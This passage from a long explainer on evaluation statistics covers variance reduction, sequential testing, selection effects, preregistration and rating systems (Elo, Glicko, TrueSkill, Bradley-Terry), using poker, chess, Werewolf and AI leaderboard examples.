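If *c* is fixed in advance, this doesn't change the average. The best choice of *c* leaves 1 − ρ² of the variance, where ρ is now the correlation between *X* and *w*. AIVAT is a control variate in which *w* measures the luck in the cards and in the known player's choices.

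Suppose an evaluator has 2,000 tasks but can afford to run an expensive model on only 100, chosen at random. A cheap model attempts all 2,000 and solves 52%, but it solves 60% of the chosen 100, so those tasks are probably easier than average. If the expensive model solves 70 of them and the evaluator estimates from earlier tests that *c* is 0.6, its corrected score is 70 − 0.6 × (60 − 52), or about 65%.

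In *Baseline*, Davidson, Archibald and Bowling (2013) build a control variate for games from an existing program's play against itself, so nobody has to write rules for judging positions. The control variate's average is known in advance because a program that plays itself and alternates seats must break even in the long run. For other tests, an evaluator could run a fixed reference agent many times to learn its average, then run it and the new agent on the same seeds.

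The reduction in variance will usually be smaller than in poker. A correlation of 0.5 removes a quarter of the variance, and a correlation of 0.7 removes about half. Matching the 54-fold reduction would take a correlation of 0.99. AIVAT reaches that level in poker because the rules and the known player's strategy account for most of the luck in a hand, and strong programs can estimate the value of almost any position.

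Zinkevich and colleagues separate the parts of a test with known probabilities, such as a dice roll, from the parts with unknown probabilities. In a simulated cyberattack exercise, the evaluator may know the odds of each network layout because the test software picks one at random. AIVAT's correction could remove the luck of the layout, but using every layout equally often is simpler. The evaluator usually doesn't know how likely the model was to choose a particular command. Even an evaluator who can see the probability of each word can't calculate the probability of the command directly from those numbers, because many chains of reasoning could lead to it.

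If the evaluator can save the state of the test, they can get around this by having the model choose its next action several more times from a saved point. The average estimated value of those extra choices replaces Σ*p*(*a*)*v*(*a*) in the formula. The extra choices come from the same distribution as the original, so the correction still averages zero. This takes a few extra steps at each saved point instead of a complete new run, but it requires a reasonable estimate of the chance of success from a half-finished attack, which evaluators may not have if no model has completed one before. On a live network or against a human defender, the evaluator can't go back to a saved state and can only average out that luck by running more attempts.

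## What goes wrong when results are watched, selected or rerun?

Subtracting luck makes each result more informative, but an evaluator still must decide when to stop, which results to report and whether to rerun a test. If those decisions depend on how the results look, even an unbiased score becomes misleading.

### Stopping at the first favourable result

Suppose two agents are equally good, and an evaluator keeps checking the ordinary 95% interval for their average score difference during a match, stopping as soon as it excludes zero. A single check has a 5% chance of a false positive. A second check at twice the length raises the chance to 8%, because the new games can make the interval exclude zero even if it didn't at the first check. Ten evenly spaced checks raise it to 19%, and a hundred to 37%. If the match and the checks continue indefinitely, the evaluator is certain to find a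 "significant" difference eventually.

Li and colleagues simulated a leaderboard on which this happens. They pooled corrected poker results from language-model agents and shifted them so that the average was zero. Each of 2,000 simulated entries then drew up to 5,000 hands from the pool, and a monitor checked the ordinary interval after every hand from the thirtieth onwards. The monitor declared a real difference for 1,227 entries, or 61%, and half of these false claims came within 59 hands. If the results had followed a bell curve, about half of the entries would have produced a false claim. The excess is probably due to the ordinary interval being unreliable after only a few dozen hands, when one or two big pots can dominate the average.

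Stopping early is harmless if the reason has nothing to do with the results. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval*, a 2026 paper on how models read price charts, mentions budget limits, withdrawn models and interim results as common reasons for cutting paid tests short. A spending limit set beforehand doesn't favour either agent, but stopping because one agent is ahead favours that agent.

The simplest remedy is to fix the number of games in advance and ignore the score until the end. The Libratus match had a fixed length, so the players had to complete all 120,000 hands even if the margin became decisive early. Sequential methods let an evaluator check after every game, but they require stronger evidence at each check than a single test at the end would.

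### Testing chess programs one game at a time

Developers of chess programs use the sequential probability ratio test, or SPRT, to decide whether a change makes their program stronger. The new version plays the old one until the results clearly favour one of two hypotheses.

For a simple example, ignore draws and suppose the hypotheses are that the new version wins 50% of games (*p*<sub>0</sub>) or 60% (*p*<sub>1</sub>). After *W* wins and *L* losses, the evaluator calculates the log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the second hypothesis explains the results:

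$$\text{LLR} = W \ln\frac{p_1}{p_0} + L \ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}.$$

Each win adds 0.18 to the running total and each loss subtracts 0.22. For error rates of 5% in both directions, the evaluator accepts 60% when the total reaches ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 and accepts 50% when it falls to −2.94. Seventeen straight wins or fourteen straight losses from the start would end the test. If the true win rate is exactly 50% or 60%, the test takes roughly 135 games on average, compared with 265 for a fixed-length test with the same error rates. The average is highest when the true win rate is near 55%, at about 230 games, which is still fewer than the fixed-length test needs.

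However often the evaluator checks the results, this test has at most a 1/19, or about 5%, chance of accepting 60% if 50% is true. Any sequence of games that ends with the evaluator accepting 60% is at least 19 times as likely if 60% is true as if 50% is true. The probabilities of all such sequences add up to at most 1 if 60% is true, so they add up to at most 1/19 if 50% is true.

Stockfish, an open-source chess program, tests changes on volunteers' computers. The Chessprogramming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* gives Stockfish's usual hypotheses as gains of 0 and 2 Elo points in fast games, followed by 0.5 and 2.5 points in slower ones. A gain of 2 points means an expected score of only 50.3%, so these tests can be very long. In one example from Stockfish's *Creating my first test*, the developers compared a loss of 1.75 points with a gain of 0.25 to check whether removing some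 code did harm. In slow games, the simplified version passed after 24,686 wins, 24,547 losses and 41,999 draws.

The games come in pairs, with each version playing once as White and once as Black. According to Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*, scoring each pair as a unit saves a substantial number of games, for much the same reason that duplicate dealing helps in poker. The project tells developers never to stop a standard test by hand unless they find a serious bug early.

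Evidence builds up slowly when a test's two hypotheses are close together, because each win is only slightly more likely under one than under the other. A tester once compared two settings of the program Komodo, one of which searched one ply (one side's move) deeper, using hypotheses of −1.5 and +4.5 Elo. The test ran until the stronger setting had 149 wins, 30 losses and 94 draws, long after the answer was obvious. Linscott replied in *sprt and margin of error* that the Stockfish project had chosen those numbers to detect small improvements.

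Evaluators can also cap the length of a test, but it may then end without a decision. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) compares chess programs written by AI agents, using hypotheses of −50 and +50 Elo and at most 30 games per pair. If there are no draws, one program must lead by eleven wins for the test to reach a decision.

### Intervals that remain valid at every check

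An SPRT indicates which of two hypotheses fits better but doesn't measure the size of a difference. For that, an evaluator can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with at least a 95% chance that *all* of them contain the true value. For an ordinary 95% interval, the 95% figure holds only for one match length chosen beforehand. With a confidence sequence, the evaluator can check the results after every hand, stop whenever the interval is narrow enough, or continue after a disappointing result.

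One way to construct it is to imagine a gambler for each possible value of the true average. The gambler assigned to zero bets before each hand that the result will be above or below zero, on terms that would be fair if the true average were zero. If the true average is zero, this gambler's money doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches twenty times the starting amount is at most 1 in 20. After each hand, the evaluator discards any value whose gambler has ever reached that amount. The evaluator therefore has at least a 95% chance of never discarding the true value.

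Li and colleagues mainly use an approximate version, whose guarantee holds only in the limit of long tests. After *t* hands with an observed standard deviation of σ̂, the interval extends on each side of the average by

$$w_t = \hat\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2(t\rho^2+1)}{t^2\rho^2}\,\ln\frac{\sqrt{t\rho^2+1}}{\alpha}},$$

where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. The evaluator chooses ρ in advance, which determines the length of match at which the method is most efficient. At that length the interval extends about 3.04 standard errors each way, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary interval. Reaching the same precision therefore takes about 2.4 times as many hands as a fixed match that happened to have exactly the right length. In return, the evaluator doesn't need to guess that length.

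Combining confidence sequences with AIVAT makes early stopping practical in poker. Li and colleagues call the combination AV-AIVAT. They replayed their 71,439 hands by language-model agents and stopped each replay when the interval narrowed to ±1 big blind per hand. The median agent needed 74 times as many hands without AIVAT as with it. At ±0.5 big blinds, none of the replays without AIVAT finished within the 4,028 to 5,000 hands available for each agent, while those with AIVAT took a median of about 57 hands.

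These targets are very coarse, though, since an error of one big blind per hand is twenty times what would be a sizeable edge for a professional. Narrowing the interval from ±0.5 big blinds to ±0.05 takes at least a hundred times as many hands, or 5,700 instead of 57. That is still far fewer than an uncorrected match would need.

The approximate method also makes more errors than a 95% method should. On the simulated leaderboard of equal agents, it produced false positives for 10.4% of entries by 5,000 hands, which is far below 61% but about twice the intended 5%. When Li and colleagues added a real edge of 10 bb/100, the method still detected it in 81% of entries.

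### What an exact guarantee costs

The approximate method relies on the spread of the results so far, which can be badly misleading. For example, an agent that breaks even on most hands but loses its whole stack of 200 big blinds once every 200 hands on average will lose one big blind per hand in the long run. Yet there is a 61% chance that its first 100 hands contain no such loss, in which case every result is zero and so is the measured spread.

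Li and colleagues' stricter method protects against this at every sample size, but the evaluator has to state a bound *B* that no result can exceed in either direction. The method limits the size of the imaginary bets, so the interval must extend at least

$$\frac{4B\ln(2/\alpha)}{t}$$

on each side of its centre, even if all the results are identical. With *B* = 200 big blinds, this comes to about 2,951/*t*, so reaching ±1 takes at least 2,951 hands. AIVAT makes the results less variable, but it can't reduce this minimum. Uncorrected results needed a median of only 1.37 times as many hands as corrected ones, compared with 74 times under the approximate method.

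Even that 1.37 has no exact guarantee. The players' stacks limit the chips won or lost to 200 big blinds, but a corrected result also includes estimated values, and nobody has proved that it stays within the same limit. For Leduc hold'em, Li and colleagues proved a bound of 117 chips on corrected results, compared with 13 on actual winnings. By the formula, this raises the minimum number of hands for a precision of ±0.5 chips from 384 to 3,453, so the correction can make an exactly guaranteed test slower. A tighter bound on corrected results would help more than better estimates of luck.

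### The best score on a list

Checking the score of one match too often can lead someone to judge it at a lucky moment. Ranking many systems puts lucky ones near the top, just as picking the top ten of a thousand coin-tossers produced apparent winners in the *DiCristina* case.

Suppose ten agents each have a true success rate of 50%, and each attempts its own random set of 100 tasks. The standard error of each score is 5 percentage points. The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected best score is

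$$50 + 1.54 \times 5 \approx 57.7\%.$$

The expected worst score is 42.3%, about 15 points below the expected best, even though the agents have equal ability. With a hundred agents, the expected best score would be 62.5%. Using 400 tasks instead of 100 would halve the exaggeration. Giving all ten agents the same tasks also reduces it, because an easy set then raises everyone's score. If the scores have a correlation of 0.47, as in the HumanEval example, the expected best score among the ten falls to 55.6%.

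In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated this "winner's curse" on 14 benchmarks. For each benchmark, they repeatedly drew a random subset of the tasks, ranked the systems again and measured how far the new winner's score on the subset exceeded its score on the full set. They then scaled this excess down to match the full number of tasks. The subsets have to be smaller than the full set so that chance differences between nearly equal systems are not mistaken for real ones.

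On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, the two leading systems tied at 79.2%, and Xu and colleagues estimate that this score was 0.9 points too high. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. The researchers couldn't clearly separate 13 of the 173 systems from the leaders. Across all the benchmarks, they estimate that the top score was between 0.09 and 3.86 points too high, with the largest error on a test of only 50 tasks.

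To check their method, Xu and colleagues ranked systems on half of each benchmark and scored them on the other half. The average error in the winner's score was 2.38 points before their correction and 0.73 after it. A simpler remedy, similar to this check, is to choose the winner on one set of tasks and report its score on a fresh set. This works without a formula for the exaggeration, but it needs more tasks.

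### Significant results from small tests

A similar exaggeration occurs when people report only statistically significant differences. In the earlier HumanEval example, the true gap was 5 points but only an observed gap of at least 11 counted as significant, so any significant result is at least twice too large. If the better model comes out ahead, the average significant gap is almost 14 points, nearly three times the truth. (About one significant result in seventy would favour the *worse* model.)

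Psychology had this problem on a large scale. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) cites a project that repeated published psychology experiments. Of the originals, 97% had reported significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did, and the repeats found effects about half as large. Weak tests and selective reporting both push results in this direction, and we can't tell from these figures how much each contributed.

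Chess engine developers see the same pattern. Stockfish's *Fishtest faq* warns that the estimated gains of successful changes add up to too much, because the sum leaves out the unsuccessful changes. When the project later tests all the accepted changes together, the improvement is usually smaller than that sum. The FAQ also advises developers to give up on an idea after four or five tries. If a useless change has a 5% chance of passing each time, it has a 23% chance of passing at least once in five independent tries. Requiring a second pass in slower games removes most of these lucky successes.

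### The best of several runs

Choosing the best of several runs changes what the score measures. If an agent succeeds on 30% of attempts, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7<sup>*k*</sup>, or 83% for five attempts. The 83% figure is useful to someone who can make five attempts and recognise a success, but someone who gets only one attempt has a 30% chance.

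Rerunning only the failures inflates the apparent success rate. An evaluator may suspect a technical fault after a failure and try again, but never question a success. Retrying each failure once raises the apparent success rate from 30% to 51%. A fair rule would define technical faults in advance and repeat every affected run, whether it succeeded or failed.

The best of several complete benchmark runs overstates a system's usual score. If the total score has a standard deviation of 2 points from run to run, the best of five runs will on average be 2.3 points above the system's mean. Someone who uses the system once can't expect those extra points, because they come from choosing the luckiest run after seeing the scores.

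### What to decide beforehand and what to publish

Preregistration means publicly recording a study's plan before collecting data. Vaccaro argues that experiments on AI agents especially need it because trying another prompt or model is so easy. As a demonstration, she ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to influence an estimate. Depending on the model, prompt and other choices, the results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher who reported only a few of these versions could have supported almost any conclusion.

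This table draws mainly on recommendations by Vaccaro, Li and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues:

| Matter | Fix in advance | Publish afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Exact model version, full prompts, tools, sampling settings and limits | Any changes to the plan, and the prompts and models tried in pilot runs |
| Length | Number of trials, or a sequential rule and the first permitted check | Results in order up to the stopping point, and the reason for stopping |
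| Scoring | One main outcome, and the treatment of refusals and crashes | All results, including excluded runs |
| Reruns | Runs per task, and whether the score is an average or a best | The score of every run |
| Comparison | Systems to compare and the statistical test | All systems' scores, with intervals and any correction for selection |

A plan can still be flexible. Vaccaro allows an evaluator to make the tasks harder if a pilot shows scores above 90%, provided the plan contains this rule. Unplanned exploration is also useful, as long as the evaluator labels it as exploratory and confirms any surprising result in a new test.

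Deciding in advance what a result would mean is particularly important for tests of dangerous capabilities. Otherwise, a developer could decide after an alarming score that the test had been too easy. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, calls on developers to state what evidence would have changed their conclusion. They get full credit only if they also say whether they had registered that interpretation beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party. Registering with a third party helps when publishing the test would be risky.

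Vaccaro defends preregistration against some researchers' objection that it is pointless when anyone can repeat an experiment for a dollar. Low costs, Vaccaro argues, make it easier to search for a favourable result, and repeating the final version doesn't reveal how many others came before it. A more serious problem with preregistration is that a researcher can secretly try many versions and then register the one that worked. Requiring people to disclose their pilot runs helps only if they are honest. A stronger safeguard is to have someone else run the registered test on tasks the researcher has never seen, because a version that succeeded by luck will usually do worse on them.

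## What do rating systems add, and what do they assume?

Players on a leaderboard have often faced different opponents, so winning 60% of games against strong ones may take more ability than winning 70% against weak ones. Rating systems account for opponents' strength and put every player on one scale. Some also record how uncertain each rating is, which matters most when luck plays a large role and players have few games. But these systems rely on assumptions about ability and luck that are not always true.

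### Elo and the Bradley-Terry model

An Elo rating predicts a player's expected score *E* from the rating gap, using the formula behind the earlier chess and poker figures. After each game, the rating changes by

$$R_{\text{new}} = R_{\text{old}} + K\,(S - E),$$

where *S* is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. The opponent's rating moves equally far in the other direction. Edelkamp (2021), in *ELO System for Skat and Other Games of Chance*, gives typical values of *K* as 16 for chess masters and 32 for weaker players. If two players rated 1,500 meet and *K* is 32, the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16.

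*K* determines how much luck affects the rating. Suppose a player's ability never changes and all the opponents are equally good and correctly rated. With *K* at 32, the player's rating varies around its true value with a standard deviation of about 53 points. That is tolerable in online chess, where ratings had a standard deviation of over 170 points, but in poker they had one of at most 30, so luck would outweigh the real differences between players. Reducing the variation from luck to 10 points requires a *K* of just over 1, at which correcting half of an initial error takes about 420 games, compared with 15 when *K* is 32.

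Edelkamp suggests removing some of the luck first. In skat, his system adjusts each result for the estimated chance of winning with the cards dealt, so winning with a poor hand earns more than winning with an excellent one.

Elo ratings also depend on the order of the games, as *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) notes. If two players start at 1,500 and each wins once, whoever won the second game ends up about 3 points ahead. That makes sense for people, whose recent games better reflect their current form, but not for a fixed AI model.

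The Bradley-Terry model avoids the problem by using all the games at once. Each player has a strength θ, and the probability that player *i* beats player *j* is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}.$$

This is Elo's curve on a different scale, with one unit of θ equal to about 174 Elo points. A computer finds the strengths that make the observed results most probable. With those strengths, each player's predicted number of wins equals the actual number. An undefeated player therefore gets an infinite rating, because no finite one predicts a perfect record. Adding a prior, which describes what the evaluator expected before seeing any games, keeps the rating finite.

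### Glicko

The statistician Mark Glickman created the Glicko system in 1995. In *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*, Glickman (2000) says Elo's fundamental weakness is that it treats all ratings as equally precise. Glicko gives each player a rating *r* and a ratings deviation, or RD, which expresses the uncertainty in that rating as a standard deviation. A new player starts at 1,500 with an RD of 350, and the 95% interval extends two RDs on each side of the rating (Needham, 2013).

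After a batch of games, the new values are

$$\frac{1}{RD_{\text{new}}^2} = \frac{1}{RD^2} + q^2\sum_j g_j^2E_j(1-E_j), \qquad r_{\text{new}} = r + q\,RD_{\text{new}}^2\sum_j g_j\,(S_j-E_j).$$

Here *q* is ln(10)/400, and *g*<sub>j</sub> = 1/√(1 + 3*q*²*RD*<sub>j</sub>²/π²) gives less weight to games against opponents whose ratings are uncertain. The expected score *E*<sub>j</sub> comes from Elo's formula with the rating gap multiplied by *g*<sub>j</sub>.

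If a newcomer beats an established player who has a rating of 1,500 and an RD of 50, the newcomer gains 175 points and their RD falls to 248. The established player loses only 5 points. Elo, with *K* at 32, would move each player's rating by 16 points.

Neither system has a separate setting for luck. A 400-point gap always means odds of ten to one, so players' true ratings are closer together in games with more luck. Glicko's usual starting rating deviation (RD) of 350 can be too large for such games, because it lets a newcomer gain 175 points from one win. If poker players' true ratings have a standard deviation of 30, most of that gain is luck, and the starting RD should be nearer 30 than 350.

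### TrueSkill and its noise parameter

Herbrich, Minka and Graepel's *TrueSkill* describes a rating system that Microsoft built for online games on Xbox. It separates skill from performance. A player's performance in each game comes from a bell curve with mean *s*, the player's skill, and standard deviation β, and the player with the higher performance wins. β covers everything that makes a player do better or worse than usual, including the luck of the cards.

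The system describes its belief about each player's skill by a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. For two players and no draws, a game changes them as follows:

$$\mu_{\text{winner}} \leftarrow \mu_{\text{winner}} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{winner}}^2}{c}\,v, \qquad \mu_{\text{loser}} \leftarrow \mu_{\text{loser}} - \frac{\sigma_{\text{loser}}^2}{c}\,v,$$

$$\sigma^2 \leftarrow \sigma^2\left(1-\frac{\sigma^2}{c^2}\,v\,(v+t)\right) \text{ for each player.}$$

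Here *c*² is 2β² plus the sum of both players' σ², and *t* is the winner's μ minus the loser's, divided by *c*. The factor *v* is the height of the standard bell curve at *t* divided by the area under the curve to the left of *t*, and *v* is larger for more surprising results.

On Xbox Live, new players start with a μ of 25 and a σ of 8.3, and β is 4.2. Beating another newcomer raises a player's μ to 29.2 and lowers σ to 7.2. If β were ten times as large, the same win would raise μ only to 25.9 and leave σ at 8.3. An evaluator who sets β too low will therefore mistake luck for skill. Herbrich and colleagues report that estimated skills lay close together in games of chance such as backgammon and UNO, much like the narrow range of Elo ratings in poker.

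The Xbox leaderboards show μ − 3σ instead of μ. A newcomer starts at zero and can't reach the top with a few lucky wins, because σ is still large.

In tests on the video game Halo 2, TrueSkill predicted the wrong winner in 32.4% of one-on-one games, against 33.2% for Elo. The gap was larger when each system predicted the fifth of games that the other rated as most evenly matched. TrueSkill was then wrong 30.8% of the time and Elo 40.6%.

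TrueSkill uses only who won, not by how much, as Guo, Sanner and colleagues (2012) point out. In poker, a player who wins one chip on nine hands out of ten and loses twenty on the tenth could get a high rating for hands won while losing money overall. For poker, it is better to apply the same Bayesian reasoning directly to average winnings per hand.

### A worked example of shrinkage

Suppose an evaluator expects a new poker program's true win rate to be near zero, with a standard deviation of 10 bb/100. The program then wins 30 bb/100 over 5,000 hands. If a single hand has a standard deviation of 14.4 big blinds, the measured win rate has a standard error of 20.4 bb/100, about twice the prior's standard deviation.

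The best estimate is a compromise between the prior and the result. The weight on the result is

$$w = \frac{\text{prior variance}}{\text{prior variance}+\text{standard error}^2} = \frac{100}{100+415} = 0.19,$$

so the observed +30 becomes about +6. The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of 9 bb/100, which leaves a one-in-four chance that the program is really a losing player.

With a luck correction that cuts the variance tenfold, the squared standard error falls from 415 to 41.5 and the weight rises to 0.71. The same +30 becomes about +21, and the chance that the program loses in the long run is below one in ten thousand. (The weight is the skill share from the study of persistence in online poker, with the prior in place of the variation between players.)

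Shrinkage can change a ranking if some records are shorter or noisier than others, but not if every player has the same prior and equally precise results. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) scores language models on mathematics contests with a Bayesian method and finds that the rankings settle faster than under pass@k, which asks whether at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. With a flat prior and equal numbers of attempts, the Bayesian method ranks models on right-or-wrong questions in the same order as their average scores. In that case, the improvement must come from counting every attempt, not from the prior.

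### Pooling models, tasks and runs

In the poker example, the evaluator had to supply the spread of 10 bb/100, but a hierarchical model can estimate the spread from the results of many players or tasks. The model moves scores only slightly toward the average if they differ far more than chance would explain, and most of the way if they differ about as much as chance predicts. In the earlier example of ten equally good agents, it would bring the lucky winner's 57.7% back to nearly 50%.

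In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to tests of AI systems. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, where a single attempt at a long task can be expensive and an evaluation may have fewer than 20 data points. Their method groups repeated runs under tasks, tasks under subdomains, subdomains under domains, and domains under models. Related groups share information through partial pooling, so a low score on one reasoning benchmark also lowers the estimate for another.

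In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. The plain average over all the questions is 78%, mainly because more of them are reasoning questions. The hierarchical estimate is about halfway between the two domain scores and has a much wider interval. That width is appropriate for predicting performance in a new domain, because two scores 37 points apart are weak evidence about a third domain.

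The prior in this example is a poor fit, though, because it implies that domains usually differ by only a few percentage points. With more than a thousand questions in each domain, the data easily override it. With ten questions in each, the same prior would make the two scores nearly equal and hide most of a real weakness at coding. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating results from the prior before fitting the model, which would show how small the implied differences are.

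They also propose calling two models equivalent when one model's interval lies inside the other's. That is risky with little data. Suppose one model solves 5 of 10 tasks and another solves 650 of 1,000. With flat priors, their 95% intervals run from 23% to 77% and from 62% to 68%, so the rule would call them equivalent. But the first model's true rate could easily be 35%. It would be safer to decide beforehand what range of differences is negligible, and to call the models equivalent only if the whole interval for their difference lies within that range.

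The follow-up study *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares four methods. On a test of AI agents, the hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of more reasoning changed only a quarter as much with the amount of data as those from a cluster bootstrap, a form of block resampling. This stability is useful, but it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because an estimate that stays close to a wrong prior is also stable. NIST concludes more cautiously that a similar kind of model measures uncertainty more efficiently if its assumptions fit the data, and that it offers some ways to check them.

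### When a new model is a real jump

Shrinkage works badly when the prior is based on old models and the new model is much better. Suppose the program in the poker example has a true win rate of +40 bb/100, four standard deviations above what the evaluator expected. After 5,000 uncorrected hands, the estimate will on average be about +8, with a 95% interval from −10 to +25, which excludes the true rate. The evaluator would need about 187,000 hands before the observed result received 90% of the weight in the estimate.

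The evaluator might not notice that the prior doesn't fit, because with a prior spread of 10 and a standard error of 20.4, an observed +40 is only 1.8 standard deviations from zero. Cutting the sampling variance tenfold makes it 3.4 standard deviations, a clear sign of a bad prior. Less noisy results reduce the prior's influence and make a bad prior easier to detect.

A prior can allow for occasional jumps. Suppose the evaluator gives a 90% chance to the usual spread of 10 bb/100 and a 10% chance to a spread of 40. With the luck correction, an observed +10 shrinks to about +7, as it would under the original prior. But an observed +40 shrinks only to +37 instead of +28, because a result that large is much more likely to come from a jump than from the usual spread.

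Xiao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation*, place new models among six older OpenAI models, which they call anchors. They ran each anchor ten times on 50 questions, then calculated how well a new model's answers fit each gap between neighbouring anchors. With 20 questions, the most likely gap had a probability of at least 65% for each of the five models tested. With ten or fewer, DeepSeek-R1's most likely gap had a probability below 50%.

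The strongest anchor, o1, solved 82% of the questions. The method therefore starts with an 18% probability that a new model is better than o1, and it puts all such models in one category. It could show that a much stronger model is better than o1, but not by how much. To measure the gap, an evaluator needs both harder questions and stronger anchors.

### Cycles and single numbers

All these ratings give a player one number per contest. They therefore assume that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. This assumption can fail in poker, as Billings and Kan illustrate with a comparison to rock-paper-scissors.

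Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 75% of the time. If each pair plays equally often, the Bradley-Terry model gives all three players the same rating and predicts that every match is even, which is wrong for all three pairings. If A and B play 300 games while the other two pairs play 100 each, A gets extra wins from a favourable opponent. The model then rates A 51 Elo points above C, although C beats A in three games out of four. More games on the same schedule would make the estimate of this gap more precise but would not correct it.

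Noise can also create cycles where none exist. If three players are equally good and one match decides each pairing, a cycle appears a quarter of the time. Adding data helps separate accidental cycles from real ones, because the accidental ones disappear and the real ones remain. *Game Arena* did this for eight language models playing the social game Werewolf. Samples of 1,000 games contained about two cycles on average. Samples of 31,472 games, the size of the full data set, averaged 0.05, and the full data set itself had none. The cycles in the samples were therefore probably noise.

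Cycles also appear when a language model judges which of two answers is better. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports them in 4.7% of testable cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) cites research showing that cycles are more common with weaker judges and with items of similar quality. Ordinary noise would produce both patterns, so a count of cycles alone doesn't prove that the judge has circular preferences. Asking the judge the same questions several times would help distinguish circular preferences from noise.

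Other cycles come from combining several goals. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) compared language models on measures such as accuracy, running time and length of output, preferring whichever model was better on most of them. Cycles were widespread, even though each measure alone ranks the models in order. More data wouldn't remove these cycles, so someone has to decide how much accuracy is worth in time or money.

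### Changing players and missing links

People improve, get tired and forget, so rating systems for people let ability change. *Glicko Boost* explains that the original Glicko adds a constant to the square of a player's rating deviation (RD), its measure of uncertainty, each rating period, up to a maximum RD of 350. TrueSkill adds a little to σ², the variance of its skill estimate, before each game. With Xbox Live's settings, this keeps σ from falling much below 0.8, even after thousands of games against opponents of known skill. With that much uncertainty, a match that looks even could really be 55–45.

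An AI model with fixed weights and no memory between games doesn't need this allowance for changes in skill, and removing it lets the rating become more precise. But if the developer changes the model and keeps the same name, a system without the allowance will average the old and new versions together. Treating each version as a new player avoids both the loss of precision and the averaging.

Ratings also require a chain of games connecting the models being compared. Bradley-Terry results determine only the gaps between players' ratings, so evaluators fix the scale by choosing one player's rating. The chess table in *Game Arena* sets the weakest model to zero. If an older group of models never plays a newer group, directly or through other models, games within each group can't show which group is better. *Game Arena* lists this as a limitation because developers often withdraw old models.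 Keeping a few old models available as regular opponents would keep the groups connected.

### The luck of the role

In Werewolf, players have secret roles and different chances of winning. The *Game Arena* version has two werewolves, who eliminate a player each night, and six villagers, who try to identify them and vote them out by day. One villager, the seer, can learn another player's role each night, and another, the doctor, can protect someone.

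The developers measured each side's advantage by having Gemini 3 Pro play all eight positions in 500 games. The villagers won 73.4% under standard rules. After rule changes such as stopping the doctor from protecting the same player twice in a row, they won 56.7%.

On these figures, if every player were as good as Gemini 3 Pro and got a random role, the side they were on would explain about 17% of the variance in individual results under the standard rules, but only a little over 1% under the revised ones. Most of the remaining luck comes from what the other seven players do. Role luck could still distort the results of a short test, but it would largely average out over about 31,500 games with random roles.

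Separating the roles is useful mainly because it shows what each model is good at. *Game Arena* calculates each model's win rate in each role and compares models only within the same role, so a model gains nothing from being a villager more often. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, did poorly as the seer, which would not show in an overall win rate.

The system moves noisy comparisons towards a tie, then combines all the comparisons through an imaginary game with three players. Two players each choose a language model and try to beat the other's win rate. The third chooses a role and gains when the difference between the two models is large, so roles that separate models well get more weight. The system then picks the most spread-out distribution of choices from which no player gains by deviating. A model's rating is its average margin over the opponents and roles in that distribution.

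This rating measures something different from an ordinary win rate because it gives extra weight to strong opponents and revealing roles. Adding a model could also change the weights, and therefore the other models' ratings. *Game Arena* emphasises that its confidence intervals are tighter than Elo's, but the leader's interval may be narrow simply because the leader is often compared with itself. This would happen if the distribution often selects the leader as the opponent, and the difference is then always zero. All eight models finished in the same order under Elo and two voting methods, so the more complicated calculation didn't change the ranking.

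### How a few votes can change a leaderboard

A leaderboard can be based on tens of thousands of results and still have an almost arbitrary winner. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the top model. They used a fast approximation to find the most influential votes, then removed them and refitted the Bradley-Terry model to confirm the change.

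| Ranking | Results removed to change first place | Total results | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Professional basketball | 17 | 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7% |

In the two Chatbot Arena votes, one preview of GPT-4 lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have unusual influence because each game affects the Bradley-Terry fit in proportion to *S* − *E*. If the stronger model had a 95% chance of winning, a loss counts almost twice as much as a loss to an equal opponent. Removing those two votes moved this preview from second place to first, ahead of another GPT-4 preview.

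The other 57,475 votes were still useful. If two models have 5,000 votes each, chance alone changes each model's number of wins by about 35, so a lead that depends on two votes is effectively a tie. But the same votes can clearly show that both versions of GPT-4 are better than the model in 43rd place. The basketball result supports this reading, since there is no doubt about who won those games.

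Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench was more robust than Chatbot Arena because it used expert judges and carefully designed questions. The gap between the top two models may matter just as much. MT-bench had only six models, and its top two were GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude-v1, while Chatbot Arena's top two were versions of the same model. Comparing the same pair of models on both platforms would help separate these explanations.

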